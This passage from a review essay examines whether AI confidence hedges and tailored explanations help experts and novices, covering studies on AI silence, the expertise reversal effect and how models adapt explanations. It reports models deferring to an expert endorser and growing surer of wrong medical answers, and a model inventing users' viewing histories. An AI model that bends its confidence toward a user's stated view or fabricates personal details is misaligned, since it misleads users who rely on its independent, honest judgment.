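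They also prove that an explanation computed from the details of a case and the model's prediction can't help an ideal reader who already has both, because she would have worked out everything in it herself. Such explanations help only because real people don't get everything out of the details they have. The same reasoning applies to a confidence score computed from the question. In medical records with chest X-rays, ideal use of all the patient information would raise the score in the biopsy task by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. Each of the four kinds of explanation that Guo and colleagues tested would raise it much less on its own.

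Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the possible gain before recruiting any participants. This would be useful in studies of confidence, because it would show in advance when a balanced choice of questions had made the model's confidence useless to everyone. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations didn't significantly improve decisions on average. Some of those studies may have used tasks that left little room for improvement.

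### Silence in place of a hedge

In the two-option example, the model's doubtful answers are no better than chance, so it could leave them out. The novice would then guess and the expert would use her own answer. If neither could look the answer up, each would score the same as with a hedge. Leaving out an answer is a very simple way to express low confidence, but people may react to it differently than to a hedge.

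Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment on personal finance. They recruited 600 Americans and analysed the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding of the instructions. Each person made eight decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read advice from an AI, and could then change their choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the advice in advance, usually in 150 to 250 words, and it always recommended a good option. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their choices were good.

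For one group, the AI gave advice on all eight decisions. For the other, it showed only "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. In the last two decisions, the AI advised people in both groups to choose a good option other than the one they had picked, and the researchers counted how often they switched.

About a quarter of the sample (115 people) rated their own financial skill highly, and the researchers classed them as experts. The table shows how often people took the advice in the last two decisions and how often their final choice was good.

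| Participants and system | Took the advice, decisions 7–8 | Good final choice, decisions 3–6 | Good final choice, decisions 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, always advised | 38% | 85% | 78% |
| Self-rated experts, sometimes silent | 53% | 82% | 87% |
| Others, always advised | 73% | 93% | 90% |
| Others, sometimes silent | 68% | 84% | 85% |

Silence made self-rated experts more willing to take later advice. It seemed to make the others slightly less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant and grew under stricter definitions of an expert, although the strictest left only about 30 people.

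Silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less likely to take the advice. Before the first silence, those who had started with a poor option took the advice about equally often in both groups (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they took it 67% of the time in the group with silences and 41% of the time in the group that always got advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of comparing the AI's views with their own, and get a rest when it is silent. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts found dealing with the AI less demanding when it was sometimes silent (2.1, compared with 2.6), while the others rated it 2.8 either way. They conclude that this reduced burden accounts for the effect, but their analysis attributes only 2.3 percentage points to it, out of a difference of about 15. The analysis found almost no remaining direct effect, but it estimated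 a single direct effect for both groups, and silence affected them in opposite directions, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants also rated the burden at the end, so their ratings can't show whether the reduced burden came before the effect.

Another problem is that the experiment compared the sometimes-silent AI with one that disagreed with its users fairly often. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always gave advice told even people who had already chosen a good option to switch to the other good one. By the end of the sixth decision, it had disagreed with its users about three times on average, compared with once for the sometimes-silent AI. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who met more disagreement took less advice later, but they could check this in only 55 people.

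People's self-rated knowledge predicted how they reacted to silence, but their accuracy did not. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about their ability matter more here than the ability itself. That is plausible, but they measured accuracy on only two or six decisions, too few to separate skilled people from lucky ones.

Because the silences were random, they contained no information about the AI's confidence. The instructions implied otherwise by describing the advice that people received as "high-confidence, high-value input". The experiment tests how people respond to a style of advising, and can't show what they would gain from an AI that was silent only when unsure.

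Random silence also did harm, because it withheld good advice. Averaged over decisions 3 to 8, self-rated experts made good choices about equally often with silences (84%) and without (83%), but the others made good choices 84% of the time with silences and 92% without. The self-rated experts who encountered silences did better in the last two decisions, partly because they started out better. Of their first choices, 71% were good, compared with 65% in the group that always got advice. An AI that withheld only its weakest answers would withhold much less good advice. But some of the advice it did give would be wrong, so greater willingness to take its advice would no longer be purely a benefit.

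Wolczynski and colleagues suggest giving new users a short questionnaire and letting the AI stay silent at times for those who rate themselves highly. This rule would treat an overconfident amateur like a professional. Both might become more receptive to advice, but when the AI was silent, only the professional would have good judgment to rely on. A model could avoid this problem by hedging its doubtful answers instead of withholding them, but the experiment didn't test this.

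### Different explanations for experts and novices

Teaching that helps a beginner can hinder a more advanced student, which Slava Kalyuga and others call the expertise reversal effect. A solution with every step spelled out helps a beginner, but a more advanced student already knows the steps, and reading them takes attention away from the problem. If this carries over to model explanations, a long rationale could help novices and hinder experts.

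There is some evidence that the most helpful form of explanation depends on the reader's experience. *eXplainMR* (2025) describes a mixed-reality system for learning heart ultrasound. Novices said they benefited most from labelled images with simple symbols, while more experienced trainees found detailed text redundant and overwhelming, and preferred subtle visual cues. These are trainees' opinions, which may not match how well they learned.

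*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measured whether explanations helped people learn. People who did well at the start benefited from short, expert-written explanations that focused on the main decision rule. Longer explanations by language models were no better than letting people learn by themselves, although other language models had rated them highly. These results fit only half of the reversal effect, since short explanations helped the stronger learners but extra detail didn't clearly help the weaker ones. The comparison between the two groups was exploratory.

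Results on formats are harder to reconcile. Szymanski and colleagues (2021) found that lay people preferred visual explanations of a model's predictions but understood written ones better. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), people with more expertise understood text better than a graph, while the format made no clear difference to the others. *Experts prefer text but videos help novices* (2023) found the pattern its title describes. The best format probably depends on the task, and people's preferences are a poor guide to it. Developers therefore can't simply use pictures to explain uncertainty to novices and text to explain it to experts.

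### Whether models can adapt

A model must also be able to write for the intended reader. *ELI-Why* (2025) tested explanations for people with different levels of education and found that GPT-4 often missed the intended level and told advanced learners too little. Explanations from several families of models were also often about equally complex, even when written for different school grades. GPT-4 is old, and current models may well do better.

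Telling a model who the reader is may not change its explanation much. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), models explained film recommendations to lay people or to readers who knew about recommender systems. The explanations for lay people avoided jargon. But reading ease, a score based on word and sentence length, changed less when the prompt named the reader's expertise than when it gave information about the recommender system. When the prompt left out the user's preferences, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. So a model that tries to personalise an explanation without enough information may add false claims.

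*Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) adjusts a model's hidden states so that it writes for a certain profession. Three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers rated explanations that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for their own group. The method adapted the explanations successfully, but there was a trade-off between how group-specific and how factual they were.

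This trade-off matters for calibration because tailoring an explanation to a reader can change what it claims. Suppose a model has 90% confidence that a drug lowers blood pressure. Its explanation for a patient might include only that claim. For a pharmacist, it might also name the receptor the drug blocks, a detail in which the model might have only 60% confidence. The pharmacist's version then needs an extra hedge about the receptor, even though the model's confidence in the main answer hasn't changed.

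Liu and colleagues' two-step system separates confidence from style, so a developer can adapt the hedges for doctors or patients without repeating the training. This works as long as the model that adds the hedges changes only the wording, because any new sentence it added would have no confidence score.

Users seem to like explanations that fit their knowledge. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that predicts a person's expertise from the content of a question and the way they type it. Sixteen people, with an average age of 23, rated answers to questions they had asked earlier. They were about equally satisfied with answers based on their self-reported expertise (4.01) and on the system's prediction (3.98), and less satisfied with answers that ignored their expertise. These ratings don't show whether tailoring the answers helped people spot wrong ones.

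### Whether a model sounds surer to an expert

A user who writes "I'm a cardiologist" may want a more technical explanation, but the model should express the same confidence in the same claim. If its expressed confidence rises because she says she is an expert, she will trust the claim too much, and if it falls, she may reject a good answer. None of these studies of tailoring seems to have measured whether expressed confidence changes.

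The closest evidence comes from *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), which told models that someone favoured a certain answer and varied that person's expertise. Without an endorsement, DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of a set of medical questions right. When the endorsed answer was wrong, its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points with the least expert endorser and by 36 with the most expert. The models could also become surer of the wrong answer. When a board-certified physician endorsed one, the entropy of a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.26. Entropy measures intrinsic confidence, so this result doesn't show how the model would word an explanation.

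But a reader may also endorse an answer in her prompt. A cardiologist might write that she thinks a patient has pericarditis and ask the model to explain the symptoms. If the model reacts as it did in this study, her message could make it more confident in her diagnosis, whether or not she is right. An explanation that faithfully reflected this confidence would sound sure, and she might take it as independent support for her view. In the two-option example, the expert benefits because the model's errors are independent of her own. If the model tends to repeat her errors, its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, and its confidence is less useful to her. She can reduce this risk by asking for the model's view before giving her own, although she may then be more inclined to defer to it.

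### Testing confidence and expertise together

To find out whom calibrated explanations help, researchers would have to test readers' knowledge of the subject, vary how closely a model's hedges match its confidence, and compare the effects on readers with different levels of knowledge. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though one may exist in a specialist field such as medical education.

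Several studies come close to testing whether calibrated explanations help readers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used six versions of the AI's response to each claim in a fact-checking task, combining two levels of detail with three levels of expressed confidence. The researchers used prompts to add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "Undoubtedly" without changing the content. They chose these phrases without regard to the model's own confidence, so the study shows how tone and detail affect beliefs, but not whether hedges that match the model's confidence would make those beliefs more accurate.

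Steyvers and colleagues matched hedges to the model's confidence only by filtering ratings afterwards, and they asked participants to estimate their own knowledge. Wolczynski and colleagues compared people with high and low opinions of their own skill, but the silences in their study were random. In the trial where physicians saw a reliability rating for each recommendation, the ratings helped, but other models produced them and no lay people took part.

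Even a study that combined both features could reach opposite conclusions about who benefits, depending on whether participants could look things up. In the two-option example, calibrated confidence helps only the expert when participants can't look things up. When they can do so with moderate effort, it helps the novice twice as much as the expert.
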